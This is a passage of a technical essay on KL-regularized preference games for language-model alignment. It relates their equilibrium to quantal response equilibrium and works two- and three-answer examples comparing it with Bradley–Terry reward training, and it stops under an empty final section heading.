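# KL-Regularized Preference Games and Quantal Response: What the Equilibrium Commits a Language Model to Doing

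## Preference games, the KL penalty and quantal response

A KL-regularized preference game is a mathematical model of training a language model on human comparisons. Two players each choose a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Each player's score is the probability that a person would prefer its answer to the other player's, minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model. The solution of this game has almost the same formula as the quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 to describe people who choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always.

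### Comparisons, scores and cycles

Most human feedback on language models comes as pairwise comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), such comparisons are more common than numerical grading.

The standard way to use such feedback, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), converts the comparisons into scores. A reward model gives each answer y a number r(y), much as the Elo system rates chess players, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

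P(y ≻ y') = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y'))))

P(y ≻ y') is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y'. It is 50 per cent when the two answers have equal scores and about 73 per cent when y scores one point higher. Training then pushes the language model toward answers with high scores.

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) use a preference model that takes both answers as input and outputs P(y ≻ y') without first scoring each answer. They suggest starting from a language model prompted to pick one of two answers, then fitting it to human comparisons by ordinary supervised learning. The only restriction is that P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to one.

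Unlike a reward model, such a model can represent cyclic preferences. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people and three answers. One person ranks the answers y3, y1, y2 from best to worst, another ranks them y2, y3, y1, and the last ranks them y1, y2, y3. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer y1 to y2, two prefer y2 to y3, and two prefer y3 to y1. To represent these majorities, a reward model would need r(y1) > r(y2) > r(y3) > r(y1), which no numbers satisfy. Condorcet described the same pattern in voting in the eighteenth century. How often such cycles occur with real prompts is an empirical question.

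Even when preferences contain no cycle, the policy with the highest average score can lose to another policy more often than it wins. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three answers have scores of 0, log 2 and log 9, and these scores reproduce every comparison exactly. Suppose the policy must give the worst answer twice as often as the best one. The highest average score then comes from mixing those two, which averages about 0.73, against 0.69 for always giving the middle answer. But the middle answer beats the mixture in 50 comparisons out of 99. This happens because a very high score on one answer raises the average a lot, while a win counts only once, whatever the margin. A penalty for leaving a starting model is a softer constraint of this kind, so it can also make the policy with the best average score differ from the policy that wins most.

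### The game and the penalty

The win rate of policy π against policy π', written P(π ≻ π'), is the probability that a person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π'. In the preference game, one player chooses π and receives P(π ≻ π'), while the other chooses π' and receives 1 − P(π ≻ π'). A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing only its own policy. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists. The players are also interchangeable, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every alternative. If a majority prefers one answer to each of the others (a Condorcet winner), the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. If preferences form a cycle, so that every answer loses to some other answer, the equilibrium policy has to randomize.

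That guarantee depends on the preference model being right about any pair of answers a policy might produce. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the policy close to a reference policy μ. The preference model may be more accurate on answers that μ tends to produce, for instance because it was trained on answers from μ, and a designer may want to stay close to a model already known to be safe. The reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which has learned from example answers but not yet from comparisons.

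The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance from it:

KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y))

The sum runs over all answers. The result, in nats, is zero only when the two policies agree, and it is infinite if π ever gives an answer that μ never gives. With the penalty included, the payoff to the player choosing π becomes

P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π', μ)

where the temperature τ, a positive number, is the weight on the penalty. The last term looks odd, since it credits one player with the other's penalty. It keeps the game constant-sum, and it has no effect on how that player should choose, because π' is out of that player's hands. The same objective now appears well beyond the original setting. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), for example, applies it to diffusion models.

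### The fixed point

Suppose the opponent plays π'. The best reply is the set of probabilities π(y), summing to one, that maximizes

Σ π(y) [P(y ≻ π') − τ log(π(y)/μ(y))]

where P(y ≻ π') is the win rate of the single answer y against π'. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must gain nothing, so the derivative with respect to π(y) has to equal the same constant c for every answer:

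P(y ≻ π') − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) − τ = c

Solving for π(y) gives π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π')/τ), where the sign ∝ means "proportional to": one divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. In equilibrium the opponent plays the same policy, and so

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ)

This is the regularized equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) writes the same condition in terms of logits, which are the model's output log-probabilities up to a constant. In this form, the equilibrium logits equal the reference logits plus the win rates divided by the temperature.

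Ordinary RLHF with the same penalty leads to a similar formula, in which the optimal policy is proportional to μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ). Everything in that expression is known once the reward model exists. In the preference game, π* appears on both sides of the formula, because an answer's win rate depends on the opponent's policy, which is also π*. One therefore has to find a policy that the formula returns unchanged when it is used as the opponent.

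We can bound how far the equilibrium moves from the reference without solving the game. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the game can multiply the reference's odds of one answer against another by at most exp(1/τ), which is about 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. The equilibrium also gives nonzero probability to exactly the same answers as the reference.

Munos and colleagues prove that the equilibrium exists and that there is only one. Existence is the easier part. Apart from the penalty, each player's payoff is linear in its own policy, and subtracting a KL divergence makes it concave, which is what standard existence theorems require. For uniqueness, suppose two policies π1 and π2 both satisfy the fixed-point formula. Take logarithms, subtract one equation from the other, multiply each answer's line by π1(y) − π2(y), and add up. The normalizing constants drop out, leaving

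τ [KL(π1, π2) + KL(π2, π1)] = P(π1 ≻ π1) − P(π1 ≻ π2) − P(π2 ≻ π1) + P(π2 ≻ π2)

Any policy wins half the time against itself, and the two middle terms add up to one, so the right-hand side is ½ − 1 + ½ = 0. KL divergences are never negative, so both must be zero and the two policies are the same. Munos and colleagues do the equivalent sum for both players at once, which also rules out equilibria in which the players use different policies.

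The argument holds only when τ is above zero. If people like two answers equally well, every mixture of the two wins exactly half the time, so without the penalty the game has infinitely many equilibria. The penalty leaves only one, the mixture in the reference policy.

The equilibrium is the target of training, but a learner can fall well short of it. Algorithms designed to approach it, such as Nash-MD by Munos and colleagues, are a separate subject. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that when the reference policy gives a very good answer a tiny probability and the temperature is low, one common online method may need exponentially many rounds to sample that answer.

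### From Luce's rule to quantal response equilibrium

*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces the economists' model to psychology experiments in which subjects compared the intensity of two lights or two sounds. When the difference was small, their choices were partly random. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the probability of choosing an option equals its intensity divided by the total intensity of all the options. Economists replaced intensities with expected payoffs.

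Luce's ratio does not work well with payoffs. It breaks down if any are negative, and it changes when one adds the same amount to all of them. With payoffs of 1 and 2, the worse option gets a third of the choices; add 10 to both and it gets about 48 per cent, although adding a constant to every payoff makes no strategic difference in a game. Exponentials cure both problems. In the logit form, a player with expected payoffs u_j chooses option j with probability

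p_j ∝ exp(λ u_j)

The rationality parameter λ sets how sharply choices respond to payoffs. At λ = 0, every option is equally likely. With two options whose payoffs differ by 5, the better one is chosen 73 per cent of the time at λ = 0.2 and more than 99.99 per cent of the time at λ = 2.

In a game, each player's payoffs depend on what the other players do, and those players also choose noisily. Goeree and colleagues illustrate this with two players choosing between two locations. The first location gets crowded, so it pays V − p if the other player goes there with probability p. The second always pays 0.5. Under Luce's ratio, the chance of choosing the first location is (V − p)/(V − p + 0.5). If each player has correct beliefs about the other, this chance must equal p. This gives p = 1/2 when V = 1 and p = 2/3 when V = 5/3.

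In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player chooses better actions more often and is right about how noisily the others choose. McKelvey and Palfrey proved in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995) that a QRE exists, and showed that in the logit version the equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes. They also fitted the model to laboratory data, and much of the research since has involved estimating λ from experiments. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2007) that the model can fit any behavior if the noise is unrestricted, so critics have asked how strongly a good fit supports the model.

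QRE are not unique in general. If two players each earn 1 for picking the same option and 0 otherwise, the game has three logit equilibria when λ is above 2. The preference game has only one because one player's gain is the other's loss, which made the terms in the proof cancel.

### The two formulas side by side

The regularized equilibrium and the logit QRE are

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ)

p_j ∝ exp(λ u_j)

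An answer corresponds to an action, and its win rate to the action's expected payoff. When the reference policy is uniform, μ(y) is the same for every answer and cancels. The formulas are then the same when λ = 1/τ, so a high temperature τ corresponds to low rationality λ.

When μ is not uniform, one can move it into the exponent:

π*(y) ∝ exp([P(y ≻ π*) + τ log μ(y)]/τ)

This is again a logit rule, for a player whose payoff is the win rate plus a fixed term, τ log μ(y). Only differences in payoff between answers matter. If the reference gives one answer ten times as often as another and τ = 0.1, the fixed terms differ by 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23, so the rarer answer needs a win rate 23 percentage points higher to be chosen as often as the other. At τ = 0.01, it needs a win rate 2.3 points higher.

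Horwitz and colleagues call the solution of the penalized game a quantal response equilibrium without qualification, and *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) likewise traces regularized preference games back to McKelvey and Palfrey. The label fits if the payoff includes the bonus, but it fits less well if the payoff means only what people prefer. A player in a logit QRE never chooses a worse action more often than a better one, whereas π* can if the reference favors the worse answer strongly enough. π* is still responsive, in that an answer's probability rises if its win rate against π* rises and everything else stays the same.

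A uniform reference would be useless for a language model. Treating the options alike is natural in a laboratory game with two buttons, but a uniform distribution over all strings of text would put nearly all its probability on gibberish, far more than any reasonable win rate could make up for. The reference also addresses an objection to the logit rule. In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu pointed out that a logit chooser picks an option more often if it is listed twice. The preference game avoids this problem if the reference splits its probability between two wordings that people find equally good, because their combined share in π* is then the same as if there had been one wording.

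### Three readings of the rationality parameter

Economists have given λ quite different meanings, and the formula alone cannot settle which is right.

One reading treats the noise as mistakes. The player tries to choose the best action but sometimes fails, and λ measures how reliably the player avoids errors. *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2000) derives the logit rule from a player who weighs payoffs against the effort of avoiding mistakes, and offers this as a foundation for quantal response models.

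Goeree and colleagues say another reading is more common in economics. In this reading, the player makes no mistakes. Each option carries an extra payoff that the player knows and the analyst does not, such as a commuter's private reasons for preferring one route, so the choice only looks random to the analyst. The "structural" version of QRE in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) is based on this idea. If the hidden payoffs are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities follow the logit rule exactly. A larger λ then means smaller hidden payoffs.

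The remaining reading attributes the randomness to a penalty for departing from a default. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start with a decision-maker who has habitual choice probabilities p0 and incurs a penalty for changing them. They assume that the penalty for narrowing down the possibilities depends only on probabilities, adds up over successive steps, and is larger for reaching less likely events. Only a logarithm meets these conditions. The decision-maker then maximizes expected utility minus a constant times KL(p, p0). The solution is proportional to p0(x) exp(βU(x)), where U(x) is the utility of option x and β corresponds to 1/τ. Ortega and Braun note that QRE is the special case with uniform p0.

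A designer who sets τ is in this last position. The penalized objective contains no mistakes or hidden payoffs, so if π* gives a less popular answer a fifth of the time, that frequency is optimal under the objective. Ortega and Braun use the penalty to represent limited resources, and they compare β to the number of balls a person draws from an urn before settling for the largest number seen so far. The designer's penalty instead reflects distrust of the preference model far from the reference, or caution about leaving a model that already behaves acceptably. The designer also chooses τ directly, whereas an economist running an experiment has to estimate λ from the subjects' choices.

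Mistakes and hidden payoffs enter the preference game through the raters. The Bradley–Terry formula is a logit rule for two options. If a preference model gives y a 70 per cent chance of being preferred to y', that figure may reflect careless raters, raters with different tastes, or both. P(y ≻ y') already includes these effects before anyone chooses a temperature.

### Rational inattention, where the agent chooses the prior

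One model from economics has a logit rule with a prior in just the place where μ stands. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, study a person choosing among actions with uncertain payoffs. The person can investigate first, by checking a bus timetable for instance, but information costs λ per unit, which they measure as the expected reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. (Their λ is a cost, so it corresponds to τ and not to 1/τ.) They prove that if the true payoffs are v_i, the person picks action i with probability

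P_i(v) ∝ P⁰_i exp(v_i/λ)

The weight P⁰_i is the probability of choosing action i before learning anything, averaged over all the situations the person might face. If nothing distinguishes the actions in advance, the weights are equal and the rule reduces to the ordinary logit rule.

Rational inattention closely resembles the regularized equilibrium, but its weights are part of the person's own optimal strategy, and they shift when beliefs or the cost of information change. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making with Adaptive Neural Network Priors* (2018) states that the best prior in a similar setting must equal the average of the choices it leads to. The KL penalty then equals the mutual information between situations and actions, which measures how much the choice reveals about the situation.

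The reference policy does not meet this condition. It comes from earlier training, varies from prompt to prompt, and does not change when the designer changes τ. A rationally inattentive person gives zero weight to any action that is worse than some other action in every possible situation. Suppose one answer has a lower win rate than another against every possible opponent. If the reference model sometimes gives the worse answer, π* does too, though with lower odds relative to the better answer than under the reference model.

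## Two answers, one of them preferred by 70 per cent of people

With only two possible answers, one can solve the preference game by hand. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, but the reference policy gives A 10 per cent of the time and B 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, but reference models often favour the answer that people like less. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, checked whether reference models gave the higher probability to the answer that raters preferred in each pair. On most of the standard datasets, the models did poorly.

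### Solving the game

Let p be the probability that the equilibrium gives to A. Any answer wins half the time against itself, so the win rate of A against the equilibrium is

0.5p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.2p

and the win rate of B is

0.3p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 − 0.2p

The difference is 0.2 whatever p is. A has the same advantage against every opponent, so the unknown policy drops out of the right-hand side of the fixed-point formula. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B leaves

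p/(1 − p) = (0.1/0.9) exp(0.2/τ) = (1/9) exp(0.2/τ)

At τ = 1, exp(0.2/τ) is only 1.22, and A's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.12. At τ = 0.1 that probability is 0.45, and at τ = 0.05 it is 0.86. A becomes the more likely answer once exp(0.2/τ) exceeds 9, or when τ is below 0.2/ln 9, which is about 0.091. Getting A 99 per cent of the time requires a temperature of about 0.029.

So at τ = 0.1 a perfectly trained model still gives B more often than A, although 70 per cent of people prefer A. A's probability rises as τ falls. It reaches 70 per cent at τ ≈ 0.066 and keeps rising as τ falls further, so the equilibrium does not generally match the share of people who prefer A.

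For any two answers, the threshold temperature is the preference margin, P(A ≻ B) − ½, divided by the logarithm of the reference's odds against A. The threshold therefore falls slowly as A gets rarer under the reference. With a 70 per cent preference for A, it is 0.044 if the reference gives A one time in a hundred and 0.014 if the reference gives A one time in a million. A designer normally sets one τ for all prompts, but the reference's odds vary by prompt. At τ = 0.05, a 70 per cent preference makes A the likelier answer only on prompts where the reference gives it more than about 1.8 per cent of the time.

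The equilibrium still reflects people's preference for A. At τ = 1, it gives A 1.20 times its reference probability and B 0.98 times. In general, this ratio is higher for answers with a higher win rate against π*. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, analyzes a rule that always picks the answer with the highest win rate against π* instead of sampling from π*. In the example, that rule picks A at every τ. Kang proves that if the true preference model is one of finitely many candidates, the chance of picking a worse answer falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. But a user who samples from π* at τ = 1 will see B 88 per cent of the time.

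### The same preference as a reward

Suppose the designer fits a Bradley–Terry reward to the same people and trains against it with the same penalty. To reproduce a 70 per cent preference, the reward gap r(A) − r(B) has to be log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The standard solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives in closed form, then makes the odds of A equal to

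(1/9) exp(0.85/τ) = (1/9) (7/3)^(1/τ)

Chen and colleagues prove the general version of the right-hand side, which multiplies the reference's odds by the raters' odds to the power 1/τ. Their result also covers direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Temperature τ | Probability of A, preference game | Probability of A, Bradley–Terry reward |
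|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.998 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | above 0.999 |

With the reward, A becomes the more likely answer when τ is below about 0.39, a threshold more than four times as high as in the game. Using the same τ in both methods therefore produces very different policies. Part of this is only a difference in units, because the reward gap is about four times the preference margin when people are almost evenly split. But the ratio of the reward gap to the preference margin also grows as people come closer to agreeing, reaching about 5.5 when 90 per cent prefer A and 9.4 when 99 per cent do.

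When everyone prefers A, no finite reward gap fits the preference. The gap goes to infinity, and the optimal policy never gives B, whatever τ is. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) use this two-answer case in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* to show that the KL penalty can stop working. They also argue more generally that the log-odds scale puts too much weight on near-certain preferences. Raising a preference from 99 to 99.3 per cent counts about as much on that scale as raising it from 50 to 60.

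In the preference game, the margin cannot exceed one half. If everyone preferred A, its odds would be (1/9) exp(0.5/τ), so it would still be the less likely answer at any τ above about 0.23. At τ = 1, the model would give it only 15 per cent of the time. This limit is useful when the preference model is wrong about A, because it keeps the policy near a model the designer trusts, which is one of the reasons Munos and colleagues give for the penalty. But it also preserves a bad habit in the reference that everyone dislikes.

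The difference matters more in small samples. When 70 per cent of people prefer A, three randomly chosen raters will all choose A about a third of the time. A reward fitted exactly to their answers has an infinite gap between A and B, and the resulting policy never gives B. The preference game would instead use a margin of 0.5 where the true one is 0.2, and at τ = 0.1 it would give A 94 per cent of the time instead of 45. That is still a large error, but the policy would give B the other 6 per cent of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this problem than the theory suggests, because reward models in practice underfit and so never reach infinite scores. DPO lacks that protection because it has no reward model.

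Identity preference optimization (IPO) maximizes the win rate against a fixed opponent, minus the KL penalty. With two answers, A's win rate is 0.2 higher than B's against any opponent, so IPO and the preference game have the same solution. With three or more answers, IPO's solution can depend on the choice of opponent.

All these formulas assume perfect optimization, and real training can fall well short of it. Chen and colleagues tested four released models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, on a set of rated answer pairs. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 40 to 42 per cent of pairs. Perfect training would have achieved a median of between 93 and 99 per cent over a range of penalty weights. The researchers attribute much of the gap to DPO, which seldom reverses a ranking that the reference model gets wrong.

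### Limits on how far the odds can move

In general, the game can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most exp(1/τ), because their win rates can differ by at most one. With only two answers in the game, the win rates differ by at most one half, so the limit is exp(1/(2τ)). At τ = 0.1 that is a factor of 148, compared with 22,000 in general. A change near the larger limit requires one answer to beat almost everything the equilibrium produces and the other to lose to almost all of it, which is possible only if most of the probability is on other answers.

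A similar limit applies to the probabilities. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that π*(y)/μ(y) always lies between exp(−1/τ) and exp(1/τ), and Kang proves the same. This holds because the formula multiplies μ(y) by a number between 1 and exp(1/τ) before normalization, and the normalizing total lies in the same range. Wu and colleagues extend the limit to Bradley–Terry rewards, but they assume that every score lies between 0 and 1. This means that at most 73 per cent of people can prefer one answer to another, so the extension does not cover the unanimous case.

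The equilibrium can give exactly the answers that the reference can, so B never disappears in the example, although its probability falls to about 1 in 2,400 at τ = 0.02 and about 1 in 54 million at τ = 0.01. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) extends this property to multi-turn conversations, where the equilibrium can reach exactly the same points as the reference.

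This property can both help and harm safety. A harmful answer that the reference gives one time in a thousand keeps a probability of at least 0.00037 at τ = 1, even if it loses every comparison. The guaranteed minimum falls to about 5 in 100 million at τ = 0.1 and is negligible at τ = 0.01.

The limit on the ratio also keeps π* from being too far from μ, and Wu and colleagues show that a learner therefore does not need special bonuses for exploring unfamiliar answers. It can act on its current best estimate, and its total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. However, their bound contains the factor exp(1/τ), which is about 10⁴³ at τ = 0.01, so it is of little use at low temperatures.

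### The win-rate identity

The fixed-point formula also determines how any other policy does against the equilibrium. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives, for every answer y that the reference can give,

P(y ≻ π*) = c + τ log(π*(y)/μ(y))

where c is the same for every answer. Now average both sides over answers drawn from some policy π. The left side becomes the win rate P(π ≻ π*). On the right, the average of log(π*(y)/μ(y)) under π equals KL(π, μ) − KL(π, π*), so

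P(π ≻ π*) = c + τ[KL(π, μ) − KL(π, π*)]

To find c, let π be π* itself. The win rate is then ½ and the last divergence is zero, which gives c = ½ − τ KL(π*, μ). Substituting this back,

P(π ≻ π*) = ½ + τ[KL(π, μ) − KL(π*, μ) − KL(π, π*)]

This identity holds for every policy π that gives only answers the reference can give. Kang proves an equivalent equation, in which a player who uses π against π* receives a penalized payoff of ½ − τ KL(π, π*). Moving the penalties to the other side gives the identity above. The results in the rest of this section are derived here from that identity, except where a paper is named.

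By the identity, a policy π beats π* only if KL(π, μ) exceeds KL(π*, μ) by enough to outweigh the last term. So no policy at least as close to the reference as π* can beat π*. In the example at τ = 0.1, KL(π*, μ) is 0.41 nats. A rival that gives A 40 per cent of the time is closer to the reference and wins 49 per cent of comparisons against π*. A rival that always gives A wins 61 per cent, but it is 2.3 nats from the reference.

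Choosing the reference itself as the rival gives the equilibrium's win rate over the model it started from:

P(π* ≻ μ) = ½ + τ[KL(π*, μ) + KL(μ, π*)]

The equilibrium therefore beats the reference unless the two are identical. In the example at τ = 0.1, the two divergences are 0.408 and 0.294 nats, so the formula gives a win rate of ½ + 0.1 × 0.702, or about 57 per cent. A direct calculation gives the same result, since A beats the reference 68 per cent of the time, B beats it 48 per cent of the time, and the equilibrium gives A with probability 0.451 and B with probability 0.549. At τ = 0.05 the win rate is 65 per cent. Lowering the temperature further cannot raise it above 68 per cent, the win rate for always giving A.

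Since a win rate cannot exceed one, the two divergences can add up to at most 1/(2τ), which is 5 nats at τ = 0.1 and 50 nats at τ = 0.01. We can also use the formula to check a trained model, by estimating the divergences from the probabilities that the two models assign to sampled answers, and the win rate from comparisons. If the two sides of the formula differ by more than sampling error, the model is not at the equilibrium for that τ and preference model. If they match, the model still may not be at the equilibrium, because many other policies could satisfy the same equation.

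A stricter measure is how much an opponent could gain against the trained model. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) compute this by subtracting a policy's worst penalized payoff from ½. The result equals τ times the KL divergence from the policy to the best reply against it, so it is zero only at the equilibrium. In the two-answer game the best reply to every opponent is π*, so at τ = 0.1 the untrained reference falls short by 0.1 × 0.294, or about 0.03. This seems small for a policy that gives the less popular answer 90 per cent of the time because the penalty for leaving the reference cancels much of what the best reply gains by winning more often.

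### How badly the equilibrium can lose

Without the penalty, nothing beats the equilibrium more than half the time. With it, some answers can, and the identity limits by how much. The two terms with minus signs can only lower a rival's win rate, so dropping them gives

P(π ≻ π*) ≤ ½ + τ KL(π, μ)

If a rival policy π always gives the same answer y, then KL(π, μ) is log(1/μ(y)), so π beats the equilibrium policy with probability at most 1/2 + τ log(1/μ(y)).

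In the example at τ = 0.1, A wins 61 per cent of the time against the equilibrium, and its bound is ½ + 0.1 × ln 10, or 73 per cent. B wins 41 per cent of the time, and its bound is 51 per cent. At τ = 0.05, A wins 53 per cent of the time and its bound is 62 per cent. At τ = 1, A wins 68 per cent of the time, but its bound is 2.8, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, prove a related result for an iterative algorithm that approaches the equilibrium. With a uniform reference over N answers, they set τ to ε/(4 log N) and show that the algorithm eventually gets within ε of an equilibrium of the game without a penalty. The distance is the gap between the highest win rate any rival can get against the policy and the policy's lowest win rate against any rival. A uniform reference gives every answer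 probability 1/N, so the bound above becomes τ log N, and the exact regularized equilibrium has a gap of at most ε/2, which leaves the other ε/2 for error in the algorithm.

### The effect of answer length

Log N is small for a game with a few buttons but much larger for text. A language model builds an answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words. The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so log(1/μ(y)) is a sum over tokens and grows with length. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and each contributes one nat on average, which corresponds to a probability of about 37 per cent. Then log(1/μ(y)) is 200. At τ = 0.01, the upper bound on how much the answer can beat the equilibrium by is 2, which is uninformative because no answer can win by more than one half.

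The bound is informative for this answer only if τ is below 0.0025. To guarantee that the answer wins no more than 60 per cent of the time, τ would have to be 0.0005. At τ = 0.01 the bound is informative only for answers shorter than about 50 tokens, and at τ = 0.1 only for those shorter than about 5.

In practice, the equilibrium need not do better than the bound guarantees. Suppose everyone prefers one particular 200-token answer to all the others and has no preference among the rest. This is the two-answer game with a margin of one half and a reference probability of exp(−200). At τ = 0.01, the game multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by exp(50), which leaves them at exp(−150). The equilibrium will practically never give the answer that everyone prefers, and that answer beats it essentially every time.

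Length also affects the comparison between two answers. If A is 20 tokens longer than B and each extra token lowers its log-probability by one nat, the reference model's odds of A against B are exp(−20). At τ = 0.01, a 70 per cent preference for A multiplies those odds by exp(20), so the two answers become equally likely. With a Bradley–Terry reward at the same τ, the same preference would make up for about 85 extra tokens. Chen and colleagues point out that preferred answers tend to be longer, which lowers their probability. When they corrected for length, the share of pairs that the four released models ranked correctly rose from 40–42 per cent to 53–54 per cent. They add that the corrected figures may mean little in practice, because it is unclear how to sample from length-corrected probabilities.

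These calculations treat each exact string of text as a separate answer, but people seldom care that much about exact wording. Suppose A is every answer that includes a worked example, and B is every answer that does not. If 70 per cent of people prefer an answer with an example, and people are otherwise indifferent, only the total probability of each group matters. When the reference includes an example one time in ten, the solution is the same as at the start of the section, whether the answers are 20 tokens long or 2,000.

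The bound on rival policies still holds in the same way. Suppose a rival gives only the reference answers that have some property, in the same relative proportions as the reference. Its KL divergence from the reference is the logarithm of one over the share of reference answers that have the property. If that share is one in ten and τ = 0.01, the rival wins at most 52.3 per cent of the time, however long its answers are.

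A similar argument covers a rival that draws n answers from the reference and submits one of them, chosen by any rule. It can submit y only if y is among the n draws, so its probability of giving y is at most n times μ(y), and its KL divergence from the reference is at most log n. Its win rate against the equilibrium is therefore at most ½ + τ log n. With 1,000 draws per prompt and τ = 0.01, that is 57 per cent. With τ = 0.1, 150 draws are enough to push the bound above 100 per cent, where it no longer limits the win rate.

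## Three answers that beat one another in a cycle

With two answers, the better one's win rate exceeds the other's by the same amount against every opponent, so the equilibrium takes one line of algebra to find. When three answers beat one another in a cycle, the gaps between their win rates depend on how often the opponent gives each answer, so one has to solve for all three probabilities together.

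### Three groups of people

Munos and colleagues build a cycle from three equally large groups of people. One group always prefers answer B to answer A, another always prefers C to B, and the third always prefers A to C. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs and picks at random. B beats A with probability 2/3, because one third of people always choose B and half of the rest choose it by chance. C beats B and A beats C with the same probability.

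Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. Every answer wins half its comparisons against that mixture, so neither player gains by changing. A policy that always gave A would lose two thirds of its comparisons to a policy that always gave B.

Now suppose the group that prefers B to A is slightly rarer, at 32.3 per cent of people, and each of the others makes up 33.8 per cent. The equilibrium barely moves, giving A and B 33.8 per cent of the time each and C 32.3 per cent. But a Bradley–Terry reward model now scores A highest, so the policy with the highest average score always gives A. If the same group were slightly more common than the others, that policy would always give B. Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium better reflects the diversity of people's preferences here and depends less on exactly who is asked.

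Their comparison leaves out the KL penalty, which makes the reward-trained policy look more erratic than it would be in practice. If every pair of answers appears equally often in the data, the fitted scores are only about 0.01 for A, −0.01 for B and 0 for C. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, a policy trained on those scores would answer A 37 per cent of the time, C 33 per cent and B 30 per cent. It would almost always answer A only if τ were much smaller than the score differences. At τ = 0.001, A's share exceeds 99.99 per cent.

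### A reference that favors one answer

With equal groups and a uniform reference, the regularized equilibrium is uniform at every temperature. Each answer wins half the time against the uniform mixture, so the fixed-point formula multiplies all three reference probabilities by the same number.

The result is less obvious when the reference favors one answer. Suppose the reference gives A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each, with τ = 0.1. We can find the equilibrium by starting with the reference as the opponent, computing each answer's win rate, applying the formula, and using the result as the next opponent. Against the reference, A wins 50 per cent of the time, B 62 per cent and C 38 per cent. The first round gives probabilities of about 0.69 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.03 for C. After about ten rounds, they settle at 0.63, 0.30 and 0.07.

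| Temperature τ | A (the reference's favorite) | B (beats A) | C (loses to A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

B triples its share at τ = 0.1 because the opponent usually gives A, which B beats. C loses to A, so the reference's tendency to give A pushes C below its reference share, even though people like C no less overall than the other two.

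As τ falls further, B becomes common enough that C, which beats B, starts to gain. C's share reaches its minimum of about 6 per cent near τ = 0.15, then climbs toward a third as τ keeps falling. This reversal cannot happen with only two answers, because the preferred answer gains steadily as τ falls.

At τ = 0.01, B is ahead of A, although the reference gives A eight times as often. Dividing the formula for B by the formula for C shows why. The two reference probabilities are equal and cancel, which leaves

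π*(A) = 1/3 + 2τ log(π*(B)/π*(C))

At a low temperature, B and C are almost equally common, so the logarithm is small and A's share is very close to a third. The corresponding equations for B and C still contain the reference's odds of 8 to 1. To a first approximation, they put B above a third by 2τ log 8, or about 4 percentage points at τ = 0.01, and C below it by the same amount. What remains of the reference's preference for A therefore benefits the answer that beats A. (At τ = 0.05 and below, repeating the formula overshoots and never settles, so one has to move only part of the way at each step.)

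### What mixing means for a user

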